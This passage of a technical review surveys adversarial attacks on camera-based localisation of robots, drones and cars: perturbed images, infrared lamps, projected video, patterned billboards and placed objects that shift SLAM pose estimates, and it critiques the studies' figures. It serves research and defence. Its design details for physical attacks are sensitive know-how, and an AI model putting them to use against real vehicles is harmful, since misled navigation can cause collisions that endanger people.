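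Regular patterns can also confuse these networks. *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) surrounds an object with a background that repeats around a centre, so it looks the same after a partial turn. DUSt3R, the forerunner of MASt3R, then predicts similar camera poses for quite different viewpoints. Backgrounds made from segments of natural textures disrupted the predictions considerably, and optimisation strengthened the effect. Much of the harm comes from the repetition, as with the chessboard.

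### Place recognition

Attacks can also target place recognition, the step behind loop closure and relocalisation. Some robots rely on it alone and take the position of the most similar stored image as their own. In *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on real driving images from the Oxford RobotCar dataset. They compared 3,876 images from an overcast drive with images of the same places in sunshine. They computed FGSM perturbations on one network, MixVPR, and tested the same altered images on three others. They measured recall, the share of images whose best match lay within 3 metres of the true place.

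| Network | Recall, clean | Recall, altered | Mean error, clean | Mean error, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixVPR | 86.2% | 24.5% | 2.9 m | 353.5 m |
| NetVLAD | 68.0% | 45.6% | 103.6 m | 338.6 m |
| AP-GeM | 71.1% | 60.2% | 50.8 m | 118.0 m |
| SALAD | 84.8% | 67.9% | 1.8 m | 2.4 m |

The attack was much weaker when transferred than on MixVPR itself, and SALAD's median error stayed at 1 metre. Malone and colleagues used the true positions to compute the perturbations, which an attacker may not know, so the figures are closer to an upper limit on the attack's effect. They did not add random noise of equal size to these driving images.

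In separate office and campus tests, the researchers altered the feature vectors that the networks compute from images. Adding random values had little effect, because random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles to each other, so adding one hardly changes which stored image is nearest. Copying values from the vector of a randomly chosen stored image was the most effective attack, especially in the office, which has repetitive corridors. Errors rose sharply once the change reached 40 to 50 per cent of the vector.

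Some robots compress these vectors into short codes to save memory. The compression splits a vector into parts and replaces each with the nearest entry in a fixed list. Like an ORB comparison, this step has no useful gradient. Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, replaced the step with a smooth approximation and ran a white-box attack at ε = 8/255. On street images of Pittsburgh, the attack cut recall within 25 metres from 85.2 to 47.1 per cent for one network with 32-bit codes, while ordinary PGD cut it to 59.6 per cent. The paper's text gives 36.9 per cent for the new attack, but its table lists that figure under 16-bit codes.

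Li and Shang's paper says they minimise the cross-entropy between the clean and altered code distributions to drive them apart, but minimising it brings them together. Their implementation presumably maximises it, since recall fell. They report no random-noise control. In outdoor tests with a ground robot and a drone, their attack gave larger position errors than a clean run, but they injected the perturbation into the localisation software once per second and did not place anything in front of the camera.

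In a SLAM system, lower recall mostly leads to missed loop closures and uncorrected drift. To distort the map with a false loop closure, an attacker would have to make the network retrieve the wrong place and also supply keypoints that pass the geometric check, which neither study attempted.

### From pixels to a road

Changing every pixel requires write access to the images between the camera and the software. An intruder with that access could freeze or replay frames instead, without knowing anything about the network. Perturbed video looks normal to a person watching it, but at KITTI's frame rate the attacker has only 100 milliseconds to compute each perturbation.

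An attacker without this access has to put the pattern in the scene, where lens blur, automatic exposure, sensor noise and often compression alter it before it reaches the software. FGSM patterns vary from pixel to pixel and differ for every frame, but a printed pattern stays the same as the camera moves. If each square of a printed pattern fills one pixel at 20 metres, it fills a block of two by two pixels at 10 metres, which a car travelling at 50 km/h reaches 0.7 seconds later.

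Pao et al. and Nemcovsky et al. accounted for the viewing angle of a flat patch, and Nemcovsky et al. also modelled how dark and bright paint would look under the scene's lighting. But their drones flew towards the patch and kept it in view, while a car usually passes a wall at the side. A sign would have to be about 5 metres by 5 metres to cover 7.5 per cent of a KITTI image from 20 metres away, and a patch covering that share of the image raised the error by only a fifth in the simulated tests.

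The recordings also differ from driving. In the TUM recordings, a person carries a camera and depth sensor through a room, filming surfaces a few metres away at 30 frames per second. A car moves much further between frames, and most of the points its camera records are distant. Of the studies above, only Malone and colleagues attacked recorded drives, and they tested image retrieval outside a SLAM system. Chen and colleagues pasted patches into driving datasets, but their experiment imitates printed patterns and belongs with the tests of those patterns.

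## Physical experiments with light and projected video

Experiments with real lamps and projectors include the effects of the lens, exposure control and room light, which computed perturbations leave out. Most experiments that targeted position estimates took place indoors, with a slow vehicle or a stationary camera.

### Drones that followed a moving light

In an early demonstration, *Controlling UAVs with Sensor Input Spoofing Attacks*, Davidson, Wu and colleagues (2016) used light to mislead two consumer drones, the AR.Drone 2.0 and the APM 2.5 ArduCopter. A hovering drone drifts with the air, so many models carry a downward camera that measures how the ground moves in the image. This optical-flow sensing is a simpler relative of visual odometry that estimates only sideways drift and keeps no map.

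Lecture slides by Brighente, in *Drones Security and Privacy*, explain the steps. A corner detector picks points where brightness changes in two directions. The Lucas-Kanade method then assumes that all pixels in a small window around a corner move together between two frames, so that each pixel gives one equation:

Ix·Vx + Iy·Vy = −It

Ix and Iy are the rates at which brightness changes across the image, It is the rate at which brightness changes over time, and (Vx, Vy) is the unknown motion. A window has many more pixels than the two unknowns, so the software finds the motion by least squares. The software then averages the motion of all corners.

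The drone's software assumes that the ground is still. If spots of light on the ground move right, it registers a drift to the left and steers the drone right, so the drone follows the light. *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), a survey, reports that Davidson and colleagues projected laser grids onto ground of varying texture.

Floor texture matters because the autopilot averages the motion of all the corners in the image. If a share w of the corners belongs to light moving at speed u, while the drone moves at speed v, the average motion is w·(u − v) − (1 − w)·v = w·u − v. The autopilot settles where this is zero, at v = w·u. If the light supplies 30 per cent of the corners and moves at 1 metre per second, the drone drifts at 0.3 metres per second. On a bare floor, the light supplies nearly all the corners, so the drone follows at almost the light's speed.

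Davidson and colleagues proposed replacing the average with RANSAC or weighted RANSAC. RANSAC would protect the drone only while fewer than half of the corners come from the light.

### What a camera records in infrared

People see wavelengths from about 380 to 700 nanometres, but silicon image sensors also respond to near infrared. Wang and colleagues pointed 3-watt infrared lamps at two Sony sensors, and both recorded light at 850 and 940 nanometres, though with different sensitivity. The lamps appeared magenta in the images. In a survey of 200 people, seven could see light above 780 nanometres and nobody could see it above 900. Cameras record the shorter infrared wavelengths more strongly, so the team worked mainly between 780 and 850 nanometres.

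A lamp makes a good keypoint because it is small and bright. FAST detects a corner when at least 9 pixels in a row, on a ring of 16, are all clearly brighter or all clearly darker than the centre pixel. When the lamp's image fits inside the ring, all 16 are darker. Wang and colleagues argue that SLAM software selects the lamps because of their unusual colour, but ORB-SLAM2 converts colour images to grey before it looks for corners, so the colour should not matter.

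The camera also picks up very little of the light that the lamps cast on their surroundings. In the team's test, a camera recorded an 850-nanometre lamp directly but not its reflection from a white or green wall, and their detection method relies on this difference. In a dark hall, such lamps therefore look like isolated dots.

An infrared filter in front of the sensor blocks most of the lamps' infrared light. Wang and colleagues estimate that the filter adds 100 to 150 dollars to a camera that costs about 1,000 dollars, or at least 600 dollars for a car with six cameras. They also warn that it could worsen night vision, because some car cameras replace some of their coloured pixels with clear ones to collect more light, including infrared. With a good filter, an attacker would have to use visible lamps. These would affect ORB-SLAM2 in the same way, but a driver could notice them. A car's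 exposure to infrared lamps therefore depends on its camera and filter.

### Seventy-four lamps in a car park

Wang and colleagues placed 74 infrared lamps (850 nm), in groups of 10 or 11, around an indoor car park measuring 22 by 85 metres. Each lamp blinked on its own schedule. A Lincoln MKZ equipped for automated driving drove through at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the straights and 4 mph in the turns. Its camera recorded 30 frames per second, and its software, built on ORB-SLAM2, matched keypoints every six frames, so the car moved about 45 centimetres between matched frames on the straights.

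Without the lamps, the estimated path was smooth and close to the real one. With them, it broke off at several places, and one stretch rose into the air. The paper shows the paths as drawings but reports neither the error in metres nor how much the result varied between runs. It also has no control run with steady lamps, so it cannot separate the effect of blinking from that of 74 extra bright points.

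The team blames mismatches between the lamps, whose descriptors are nearly identical because each lamp is a bright dot on a dark background. According to Xu and colleagues, ORB-SLAM2 normally searches for a match within 15 pixels of the predicted position. This limit should prevent most mismatches when the lamps are close to the camera, but not when they are far away. With a focal length of 700 pixels, two lamps one metre apart are 70 pixels apart in the image from a distance of 10 metres, but only 14 pixels apart from 50 metres.

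Blinking makes the confusion worse because it can get wrong matches past the usual test for ambiguity. If a lamp goes dark and its neighbour lights up, only the wrong candidate is left, so the match passes. When every lamp is lit half the time at random, about half of the lamps lit in one image are dark in the next image it is compared with.

Random blinking scatters these wrong matches, so robust estimation can discard them, but it may then have few matches left in a hall with plain walls. One would expect this to cause the sudden jumps and gaps that Wang and colleagues show. Lamps that light up one after another, like the warning lights at some roadworks, would instead shift many matches in the same direction, which is harder for RANSAC to handle. None of these studies tested such lamps.

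The Lincoln also carried LiDAR, radar and ultrasonic sensors. The published paths come from the SLAM process, and the experiment did not establish whether the car's fused position would also have moved. The team had permission to use the car park, and they say that staff could notice somebody installing the lamps.

### Moving patterns in front of a stationary camera

In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) filled much of a camera's view with moving video, a method they call Phantom Path. The camera stood still for 30 seconds while ORB-SLAM3 processed its images, so any difference between its estimated start and end positions was an error. They first simulated the scene, then repeated it with an Epson projector aimed at a white screen and an Intel RealSense D435i camera 0.8 to 1.3 metres from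 the screen.

The team compared three black-and-white patterns that moved steadily in one direction. In 900 frames of video, FAST found 10.2 million corners in a pattern of fractal noise (about 11,400 per frame), 1.4 million in an artistic pattern and none in a checkerboard. FAST needs nine pixels in a row from a ring of 16, but where four squares of a checkerboard meet, the ring splits into four arcs of about four pixels each. Pao and colleagues' chessboard, however, worked well on SuperPoint, so a pattern that disrupts one detector can go almost undetected by another.

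The table gives the estimated shift in the units that Ebine and colleagues report as metres. "Lost" means that tracking failed partway through.

| Distance (m) | Screen's share of view, simulated | Noise, simulated | Artistic, simulated | Noise, real, noon | Noise, real, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 103% | 124.7 | 38.7, lost | 231.1 | 227.5 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 114.9 | 115.2 | 204.1 | 221.7 |
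| 1.0 | 66% | 96.8 | 104.8 | 199.8 | 195.3 |
| 1.1 | 54% | 81.0 | 88.0 | 176.9 | 175.4 |
| 1.2 | 46% | 12.7, lost | 92.6 | 162.2 | 155.4 |
| 1.3 | 39% | 18.3, lost | 12.5, lost | 152.3 | 145.3 |

The artistic pattern caused the largest shift, 252, at 0.8 metres at night with the real camera. The checkerboard prevented ORB-SLAM3 from starting, except in two simulated runs, where the system lost tracking after a shift of at most 0.5.

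Ebine and colleagues suggest that the attack weakens when the screen fills less than about half of the view. This resembles the majority vote in RANSAC, although RANSAC counts matches rather than area. The artistic pattern still produced a shift of 92.6 when the screen filled 46 per cent of the view.

In all three runs at 1.2 and 1.3 metres, ORB-SLAM3 lost tracking and the path stopped growing, so the small shifts there also don't show that it kept its position. A vehicle could notice that failure, whereas at 1.1 metres it would have received a steady and completely false motion.

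Darkness had less effect than the team's summary suggests. The team reports slightly larger shifts at night, especially with the artistic pattern, but in its figures the night value was higher in only 5 of 12 comparisons, and the averages were almost equal, at 191 for noon and 189 for night. The projector was apparently bright enough at any hour when used indoors at this distance.

### Why the reported metres probably have no true scale

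The paper does not specify whether ORB-SLAM3 used one camera or the RealSense's depth measurements. If it used one camera, the "252 metres" would be 252 units of arbitrary length.

The results suggest that the system used a single camera. A picture that slides across a screen at a fixed speed looks like a camera moving sideways at that speed, whatever the distance to the screen. A system with a known scale should therefore report about the same shift at 0.8 metres as at 1.3. A single-camera ORB-SLAM system sets its unit of length at start-up from the typical depth of its first map points. If those points lie on the screen, the reported shift should be inversely proportional to the distance, so the product of the two should stay constant. In the noon tests with fractal noise, the shift fell by a third, from 231 to 152, while the product stayed between 184 and 200.

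Ebine and colleagues attribute the decline to the screen filling less of the view, and the real camera's larger shifts to its seeing more of the screen than the simulated camera did. The second explanation is incomplete, because at 0.8 metres the screen already filled the simulated camera's entire view, and the shift reported for the real camera was still nearly twice as large. A different arbitrary unit in each run would explain both the decline and the larger shifts. The experiment shows that ORB-SLAM3 can report a long, steady movement for a stationary camera, but it does not establish how many metres a vehicle would misjudge.

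The D435i contains an inertial sensor, but the test used only camera images. Ebine and colleagues recommend inertial sensors and LiDAR as a defence. An accelerometer would help mainly at the start of the false motion, when it could show that the vehicle never accelerated. If the pattern starts moving very slowly, the missing acceleration would be harder to distinguish from the sensor's small errors.

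A related test suggests how much inertial data can limit the damage. *LBDU-VIO* (2026), a study of odometry that combines camera and inertial data, used software to shift all pixels of a drone recording sideways, from 0 to 10 pixels over 5 seconds, and repeated this every 15 seconds. The full shift corresponds to a false turn of 1.25 degrees. The typical orientation error was close to that, at 1.38 degrees for the study's own system and 1.78 for a competing one. The image shifted by about a tenth of a pixel per frame, far slower than a projected video would need to move to simulate a moving vehicle.

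Ebine and colleagues doubt that their attack would work outdoors. ORB-SLAM3 is much less accurate there, so they think outdoor drones are unlikely to depend on it. The camera also has to come within about one metre of the projection. They let a simulated drone steer by the false estimate, but only indoors.

### A projected tree and a moving robot

Xu and colleagues used a 3,500-lumen projector to attack a moving robot, a small ground vehicle with a GoPro camera and ORB-SLAM3. The robot drove slowly towards a corner of a room where the natural keypoints came from a few wall switches. The team projected a large tree on the wall, kept it still until the software had stored its corners as map points, and then moved it sideways. The estimated position shifted with the tree, and the robot hit a wall while trying to return to its course.

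The waiting period matters because the corners of a still tree become map points. When the tree then moves, most of the stored points in view move together, and the few switches become the outliers. If the tree moves from the beginning, its corners have to outnumber the existing map points in every frame.

Xu and colleagues repeated each physical test 20 times and varied the conditions, which the other experiments did not do. The attack on the estimated pose succeeded about as often at lower image resolutions and higher speeds, because it depends on the tree's share of the map points rather than their number. But they simulated the higher speeds by skipping frames in recordings of a slow robot, which triples the distance between images without adding the motion blur of a fast drive. They left strong sunlight, rain and crowded scenes for later work.

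### Headlights, lasers and projectors on the road

Recent work on road lighting has produced little evidence about camera-based positioning. *Visible Light Communication Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle vSLAM Systems* (Alagappan, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Padua, considers an attacker who manipulates the LED headlights and taillights that vehicles modulate to exchange data. The thesis used simulated light in all its tests rather than shining real lamps into a camera. It added a single high beam, a pair of high beams and an intense taillight to KITTI images and ran visual SLAM on them in MATLAB. A further test combined two headlights with an adversarial patch.

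The thesis also says that visual SLAM uses headlights and brake lights to recognise what other vehicles are doing, which is actually the task of a car's object detector. For SLAM, a headlight is a bright shape that moves with another vehicle and whose glare can hide real corners. Editing a headlight into a finished image also leaves out the bands that a rapidly modulated light can cause in a rolling-shutter camera's images.

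Other recent light experiments target object detectors and classifiers. Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *Blinded by the beam*, studied a fixed laser that disrupts a vehicle's object detection without constant adjustment. *VIPA* (2026) describes projected patterns that mislead several image classifiers from several viewpoints. The 2026 paper *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* notes that most earlier light attacks targeted narrow tasks such as recognising traffic signs. The success rates of these attacks, like those of the hardware attacks on object detectors, are weak evidence of their effect on SLAM.

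Researchers have tested light attacks on the localisation of a moving vehicle that uses LiDAR. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) demonstrated laser spoofing on a moving vehicle. *MirrorDrift* (2026) used moving mirrors to create ghost points and caused errors of at least 3.4 metres in three LiDAR SLAM programs. These methods don't carry over to cameras because LiDAR measures distance with its own laser pulses. However, they show that LiDAR, which Ebine and colleagues recommend as a check on the camera, can also be wrong.

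### Daylight, distance and speed compared

Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2021) provide the main daylight comparison, although they attacked obstacle avoidance rather than localisation. They aimed two projectors with zoom lenses at stereo cameras, creating false matches between the left and right images that made the software calculate the depth of a nonexistent obstacle. They tested the attack outdoors in darkness and in daylight of 4,000 lux.

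| Study | Light | Camera | Distance | Surroundings | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Laser grids on the ground | Hovering drone | Height of the drone | Ground of varying texture | Drone drifts |
| Wang and colleagues | 74 infrared lamps | Car at 4 to 5 mph | Across a hall of 22 × 85 m | Indoor car park | Broken path, no error figure |
| Ebine and colleagues | Projector on a screen | Stationary | 0.8 to 1.3 m | Indoors, noon and night | Shift of up to 252 units |
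| Xu and colleagues | 3,500-lumen projector on a wall | Slow ground robot | Within a room | Indoors | Shifted pose, collision |
| Zhou and colleagues | Two projectors into the lenses | Stereo camera | Long range | Outdoors, 0 and 4,000 lux | False obstacle depth |

Light aimed into a lens is much easier to see in daylight than a picture projected onto a wall. A projector's 3,500 lumens, spread evenly over 2 square metres, give 1,750 lux, several times the lighting of a normal office. In daylight of 4,000 lux, this adds 44 per cent to the brightness of the wall. In direct sun of 100,000 lux, it adds less than 2 per cent, or roughly two of 255 grey levels on a mid-grey surface. ORB-SLAM's default settings require a difference of at least seven levels.

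A picture's share of the camera's view falls with the square of its distance. The simulated screen that filled 54 per cent of the view from 1.1 metres would fill less than 1 per cent from 10 metres. To fill 54 per cent of a KITTI camera's view from 20 metres, a projection would have to cover about 195 square metres of wall. The 3,500-lumen projector would light that area to 18 lux, about as much as good street lighting. A smaller picture could be enough where the rest of the scene has few corners, such as in a tunnel or a dark garage.

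A faster car is exposed to the attack for less time. At 50 km/h, a car crosses the last metre before a screen in 0.07 seconds, less than the interval between two KITTI frames. It would cross the 85-metre car park in 6 seconds, compared with 38 at the Lincoln's speed. The method of Xu and colleagues gives the software time to map a still picture before the picture moves, so it suits a vehicle that is parking or waiting better than one in flowing traffic.

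## Physical experiments with printed patterns and placed objects

Printed posters work unattended in daylight, whereas projected images need a power supply and dim surroundings. In the main road test, described in *Adversary is on the Road* (2024), Chen, Wang and colleagues put patterned billboards beside the road and drove a car running visual SLAM past them. Xu and colleagues, who projected a tree onto a wall, also used printed patterns, vans, traffic cones and whiteboards to cause particular failures.

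### How a billboard confuses feature matching

Chen and colleagues hid small black and white dots in ordinary advertisements. The FAST detector finds the dots easily because each one contrasts sharply with its surroundings. But their descriptors are nearly identical, so the software may match a dot to its neighbour in the next frame, as it did with the infrared lamps in the car park. If the dots move by exactly one spacing between frames, each lands where its neighbour was, and the pattern seems to stand still, like a wagon wheel in an old film. The software would then underestimate the car's motion. Two of the reported results seem to fit this explanation. In one, the estimated path stopped after 35 metres, and in the other, a robot driving along a corridor seemed to stay in one place.

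The attacker in this study knows which kind of SLAM system the victim uses but not its internal settings. Before the attack, the attacker drives an identical vehicle through the site and adjusts the pattern to the recorded images. At the three sites where Chen and colleagues tested unadjusted billboards, the billboards only slightly affected the results, and adjusting them strengthened the attack by 60 per cent on average. In a separate control, they changed random pixels in driving images. The software rarely selected those pixels as keypoints, and its map did not get worse.

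They report no control run with an ordinary advertisement of the same size in the same place. The unadjusted billboards come closest. They call the patterns unnoticeable but report no test with human viewers.

### Results on the road

The test car, a BMW X3 with an Orbbec Astra Pro camera, drove through five sites, each 20 to 80 metres long. High-precision satellite positioning recorded its true path. Chen and colleagues tested ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and three other programs. DynaSLAM extends ORB-SLAM2 by removing moving objects from the images, while pl-SVO and SVO Pro follow image points partly by comparing pixel brightness directly. The table gives each program's root-mean-square error in metres without and with the billboards.

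| Site | ORB-SLAM2 | DynaSLAM | ORB-SLAM3 | pl-SVO | SVO Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 13.54 → 18.04 | 11.85 → 20.36 | 10.17 → 14.40 | 16.39 → 22.25 | 15.28 → 20.30 |
| Rural road | 12.14 → 20.30 | 13.03 → lost | 13.92 → 25.40 | 15.36 → 22.92 | 12.03 → 25.64 |
| Warehouse | 14.95 → lost | 14.35 → 20.05 | 11.51 → 20.19 | 12.96 → 23.37 | 16.84 → 27.97 |
| City centre | 8.69 → 18.93 | 8.34 → 20.17 | 9.92 → 14.22 | 15.39 → lost | 15.60 → 22.18 |
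| Parking garage | 7.20 → 16.15 | 8.10 → 16.33 | 7.55 → 13.09 | 13.32 → 21.51 | 10.33 → 19.70 |

In the 22 cases where the program kept tracking, the billboards raised the error by 33 to 142 per cent. In the other three, the program lost track. DynaSLAM's filter for moving objects gave no protection, as one would expect, since billboards don't move.

Chen and colleagues attribute the large errors on the rural road and in the warehouse to a lack of natural corners, which makes the software rely more on the billboard. The results for ORB-SLAM3 fit this explanation. Its error rose by 82 per cent on the rural road and 75 per cent in the warehouse, but by only 42 to 43 per cent on the campus and in the city centre. The results for the other programs fit it less well. ORB-SLAM2 and DynaSLAM more than doubled their errors in the city centre, but DynaSLAM's error rose by only 40 per cent in the warehouse.

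Larger and more numerous billboards generally did more harm. The team placed one to four square billboards, with sides of 20, 30 or 40 inches (51, 76 or 102 centimetres), on the same side of the road. The smallest had much less effect, even when several together covered the same area as a medium one. With a focal length of 718 pixels, a 51-centimetre board is only 37 pixels wide from 10 metres away.

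Billboards at the roadside also did more harm than billboards straight ahead. Chen and colleagues attribute this to points at the side moving faster through the image, which agrees with the geometry of forward motion. They do not give the car's speed, although it should matter a lot. Xu and colleagues found that small roadside objects rarely become map points when the vehicle drives fast.

### Why the clean errors are a problem

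ORB-SLAM3's estimates were too inaccurate to steer a car by, even without a billboard. Their error was already 7.55 to 13.92 metres, at least twice the width of a lane, which is about 3.7 metres. Chen and colleagues point out that the error under attack exceeded 13 metres at every site.

These results are poor. A program that reported no movement while the car drove 80 metres at constant speed would have an error of 80/√12, or about 23 metres, after alignment. On the rural road, ORB-SLAM3 had more than half that error without any attack.

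A missing length scale could explain much of this. The Astra Pro can measure depth by projecting an infrared pattern, which works well at short distances but poorly in sunlight. The study does not specify whether the SLAM programs used this depth or only the ordinary images. On KITTI recording 07, the errors on clean images were 3.31 metres for ORB-SLAM2 and 3.37 for ORB-SLAM3. ORB-SLAM's developers had reported 3.36 metres for one camera and 0.5 metres for stereo on that recording, so Chen and colleagues probably used one camera.

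If the BMW's estimate also came from one camera, its scale was arbitrary until somebody adjusted it. The researchers probably did not fit the scale, because four of the errors under attack are larger than 23 metres, which would be impossible with a fitted scale on an 80-metre route at constant speed. Without fitting, a path estimated at half its true length would by itself add an error of 11.5 metres, about as large as many of the clean errors in the table.

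The results also vary a lot between runs. To test their defence, which a later section covers, Chen and colleagues attacked the same programs again in the city centre and the parking garage. In the garage, pl-SVO had an error of 4.09 metres under attack, compared with 21.51 metres in the first test and 13.32 metres with no billboard. In the city centre, ORB-SLAM2 lost tracking, although it had completed the first test. They do not state how often they repeated each run. An increase of 40 per cent in a single pair of runs is therefore weak evidence, while the rise in all 22 pairs is much harder to explain by chance.

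### Rain and traffic without an attacker

Chen and colleagues also varied the lighting, the weather and the number of moving objects on the road. The table lists the errors in metres without and with billboards.

| Condition | ORB-SLAM2 | DynaSLAM | ORB-SLAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 lux | 9.25 → 14.31 | 8.16 → 15.33 | 9.34 → 15.66 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 lux | 3.22 → lost | 4.48 → 16.30 | 3.92 → 14.40 |
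| Above 10,000 lux | 3.06 → 12.20 | 4.50 → 15.59 | 3.45 → 14.75 |
| Sunny | 2.59 → 10.27 | 3.63 → 11.50 | 2.59 → 9.40 |
| Light rain | 14.10 → 19.82 | 14.11 → lost | 10.82 → 14.20 |
| Heavy rain | lost → lost | lost → lost | 9.10 → lost |
| Fewer than 5 moving objects | 5.70 → 17.36 | 3.14 → 15.20 | 3.26 → 16.06 |
| 5 to 10 moving objects | 9.24 → 16.33 | 6.29 → 13.85 | 10.04 → 14.22 |
| More than 10 moving objects | 10.74 → 12.05 | 7.28 → 10.00 | 13.20 → 14.05 |

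The billboards worked in bright daylight, unlike projected pictures. In good conditions, the errors without an attack were also much smaller than at the five sites, so these runs show the attack's effect more clearly.

Heavy rain alone made ORB-SLAM2, DynaSLAM and pl-SVO lose track, so the test could not show any effect of the billboards on them. Light rain alone harmed all three programs in the table more than the billboards did in sunshine. ORB-SLAM3's error, for example, was 10.82 metres in light rain and 9.40 metres with billboards in the sun. Hefny and colleagues had found that even extreme simulated rain added only 4 centimetres to the error of ORB-SLAM3 with stereo cameras. Chen and colleagues give no rainfall rate, but the large gap between the two studies' results suggests that their camera set-up was fragile.

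Busy traffic had a similar effect. With more than ten moving objects in view, ORB-SLAM3's error without the billboards was 13.20 metres, about four times its error in a quiet scene, and the billboards added less than a metre.

With billboards, ORB-SLAM3's error stayed between 9 and 16 metres in every condition in which it kept tracking, regardless of its clean error. The percentage increase was therefore largest where the clean error was smallest. An estimated path that stops early would produce this pattern, because its error depends mainly on how far the car drives after that point.

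### Billboards pasted into recorded drives

The headline figure of an error "up to 713%" matches DynaSLAM's result on KITTI 07, where the team pasted patches into the images, and not a result from the road. DynaSLAM's error rose from 3.25 to 23.20 metres, which is 714 per cent of the original error, or an increase of 614 per cent. The largest increase with the real car was 393 per cent, for ORB-SLAM3 with fewer than five moving objects present.

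Chen and colleagues used four public driving datasets, recorded in cities, in the countryside and in a parking garage.

| Recording | ORB-SLAM2 | DynaSLAM | ORB-SLAM3 | pl-SVO | SVO Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI 07, city | 3.31 → 20.39 | 3.25 → 23.20 | 3.37 → 14.50 | 17.62 → 23.21 | 14.77 → 21.82 |
| RobotCar, city | 12.77 → lost | 9.04 → 19.73 | 8.11 → 15.24 | 15.60 → 22.29 | 18.73 → lost |
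| 4Seasons, countryside | 5.27 → 26.03 | 5.63 → 17.29 | 3.22 → 11.59 | 10.17 → lost | 12.49 → lost |
| Complex Urban 28 | 10.73 → 34.94 | 9.28 → 28.35 | 9.30 → 31.05 | 16.47 → 29.30 | 15.90 → 25.15 |
| 4Seasons, garage | 3.78 → lost | 1.58 → 9.20 | 1.60 → 8.37 | 14.75 → lost | 10.03 → lost |

The accompanying text claims that all five systems lost track at some point, but DynaSLAM and ORB-SLAM3 completed all five recordings.

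Each pasted patch measured 80 by 80 pixels, about 1.4 per cent of a KITTI image. A 40-inch billboard looks that large from 9 metres away, and a 20-inch one from less than 5 metres. Chen and colleagues warped the patches to fit the viewing angle, but pasting does not reproduce the print quality, glare and lens blur that affect a real patch. It is unclear how long the patches were shown. They report selecting 20 to 40 frames on average, or 2 to 4 seconds of driving at KITTI's frame rate, but their plot for recording 07 marks an attack from second 10 to second 50.

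It is also surprising that a patch covering only 1.4 per cent of the image had such a large effect. Nemcovsky and colleagues needed patches covering 7.5 to 22 per cent of the image to mislead a learned odometry model in simulation. ORB-SLAM spreads its keypoints over the image, so such a small patch should supply few of the matches unless the rest of the scene is nearly empty. In Chen and colleagues' preliminary road test, the software matched every keypoint outside the pattern correctly. The study does not report how many matches came from the patch, so it is unclear how the patch outweighed the others.

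The team repeated the experiment indoors with a small wheeled robot on routes of 5 to 20 metres. ORB-SLAM3's error rose from 1.52 to 7.02 metres in a corridor and from 1.37 to 3.26 metres in an office. In a separate test, the robot steered by the false estimate and hit a wall.

### Four failures that an attacker might choose

Xu and colleagues criticise patches of this kind because they create errors without determining what the errors will be. Their own framework, SLAMTricker, first searches a recording of the victim's route for weak moments and then calculates where to put objects. It aims at one of four failures, two of them in tracking, one in local mapping and one in loop closure:

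- **A shifted pose.** During tracking, the software adjusts only the current pose and treats the map as fixed. If most matched points in view move together, the pose moves with them.
- **Forced relocalisation.** An object covers real corners until too few matches remain. The robot then has to slow down or stop while the software searches the map for its position.
- **Corrupted map points.** An object can hide good points for long enough that the software deletes them, or add stable false points that the software stores.
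- **A false loop closure.** Similar objects in two places make the software conclude that it has returned to the first.

Only the first and last failures directly give the vehicle a false position. Relocalisation causes a delay that the vehicle can detect, and a damaged map may do no harm until the vehicle uses it again.

A vehicle waiting at a red light is vulnerable to a shifted pose because its view hardly changes, so the software adds no new keyframes, whose bundle adjustment could correct the error. Xu and colleagues get their figure of 600 to 900 frames by assuming that lights stay red for 60 to 90 seconds. However, the guide they cite covers the length of the whole signal cycle, including the green phase, so the wait is probably shorter.

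### Why dense clusters matter most

Scattered map points make an attack difficult, because the attacker would need objects in many parts of the view. If the points lie close together, one object can hide or shift many of them. Xu and colleagues measure this with a density for each map point, which is the number of other map points within a fixed distance τ of it in the image:

dᵢ = number of points j ≠ i with ‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖ ≤ τ

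Here mᵢ is the image position of map point i. The attack ratio R is the share of map points in the frame whose density reaches a chosen limit. If a frame has 100 map points and 60 of them reach the limit, R is 0.6.

A scene with few map points can still have a high R. In a dark hall with a few bright windows, for example, nearly all of the few map points lie on the windows. The EuRoC drone recordings include such a hall, and the researchers found it easy to force relocalisation there by covering some of the windows. Corridors and highways also concentrate points in small areas or along lines. Xu and colleagues consider a scene with objects spread across the whole view unsuitable for their attacks.

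### SLAMTricker on recordings and on a robot

The dataset tests covered ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM on KITTI, 4Seasons, EuRoC and TUM, with 20 repetitions of each attack. The images were already recorded, so the researchers had to edit the objects into them.

| Failure | Recorded example | Robot test |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted pose | A patterned truck moves slowly in front of a car at a junction | The projected tree |
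| Forced relocalisation | One object on a highway hides 7 of 16 matches | A second robot carrying white paper overtakes and blocks the view |
| Corrupted map points | A white van cuts the points in a highway keyframe from 56 to 21 | A cone and a patterned board appear before the second lap of a laboratory |
| False loop closure | A patterned truck appears at two different places | Identical patterned boards stand in two similar parts of a corridor |

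The two highway examples use KITTI recording 01, on which the 2015 single-camera version of ORB-SLAM lost track without any attack. Tracking is already close to failure in a frame with only 16 usable matches, and a passing lorry could hide seven of them. The examples show that SLAMTricker can find frames where tracking is weak, but not that the same object would disrupt a well-tracked frame.

It is similarly unclear how much the patterns on the truck add to the attack, because a plain truck that fills the view also moves as one body, and Xu and colleagues do not report a run with one. DynaSLAM should filter out moving vehicles, so it is a natural test of whether the truck attack survives such a filter, but their discussion compares the datasets and does not explain how the three programs differed.

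Pose shifts succeeded about equally often on all four datasets, and map damage succeeded often on all of them. The success of forced relocalisation depended on how the points were distributed. False loops were difficult to create on EuRoC and TUM, where the researchers found few pairs of places similar enough to be mistaken for each other.

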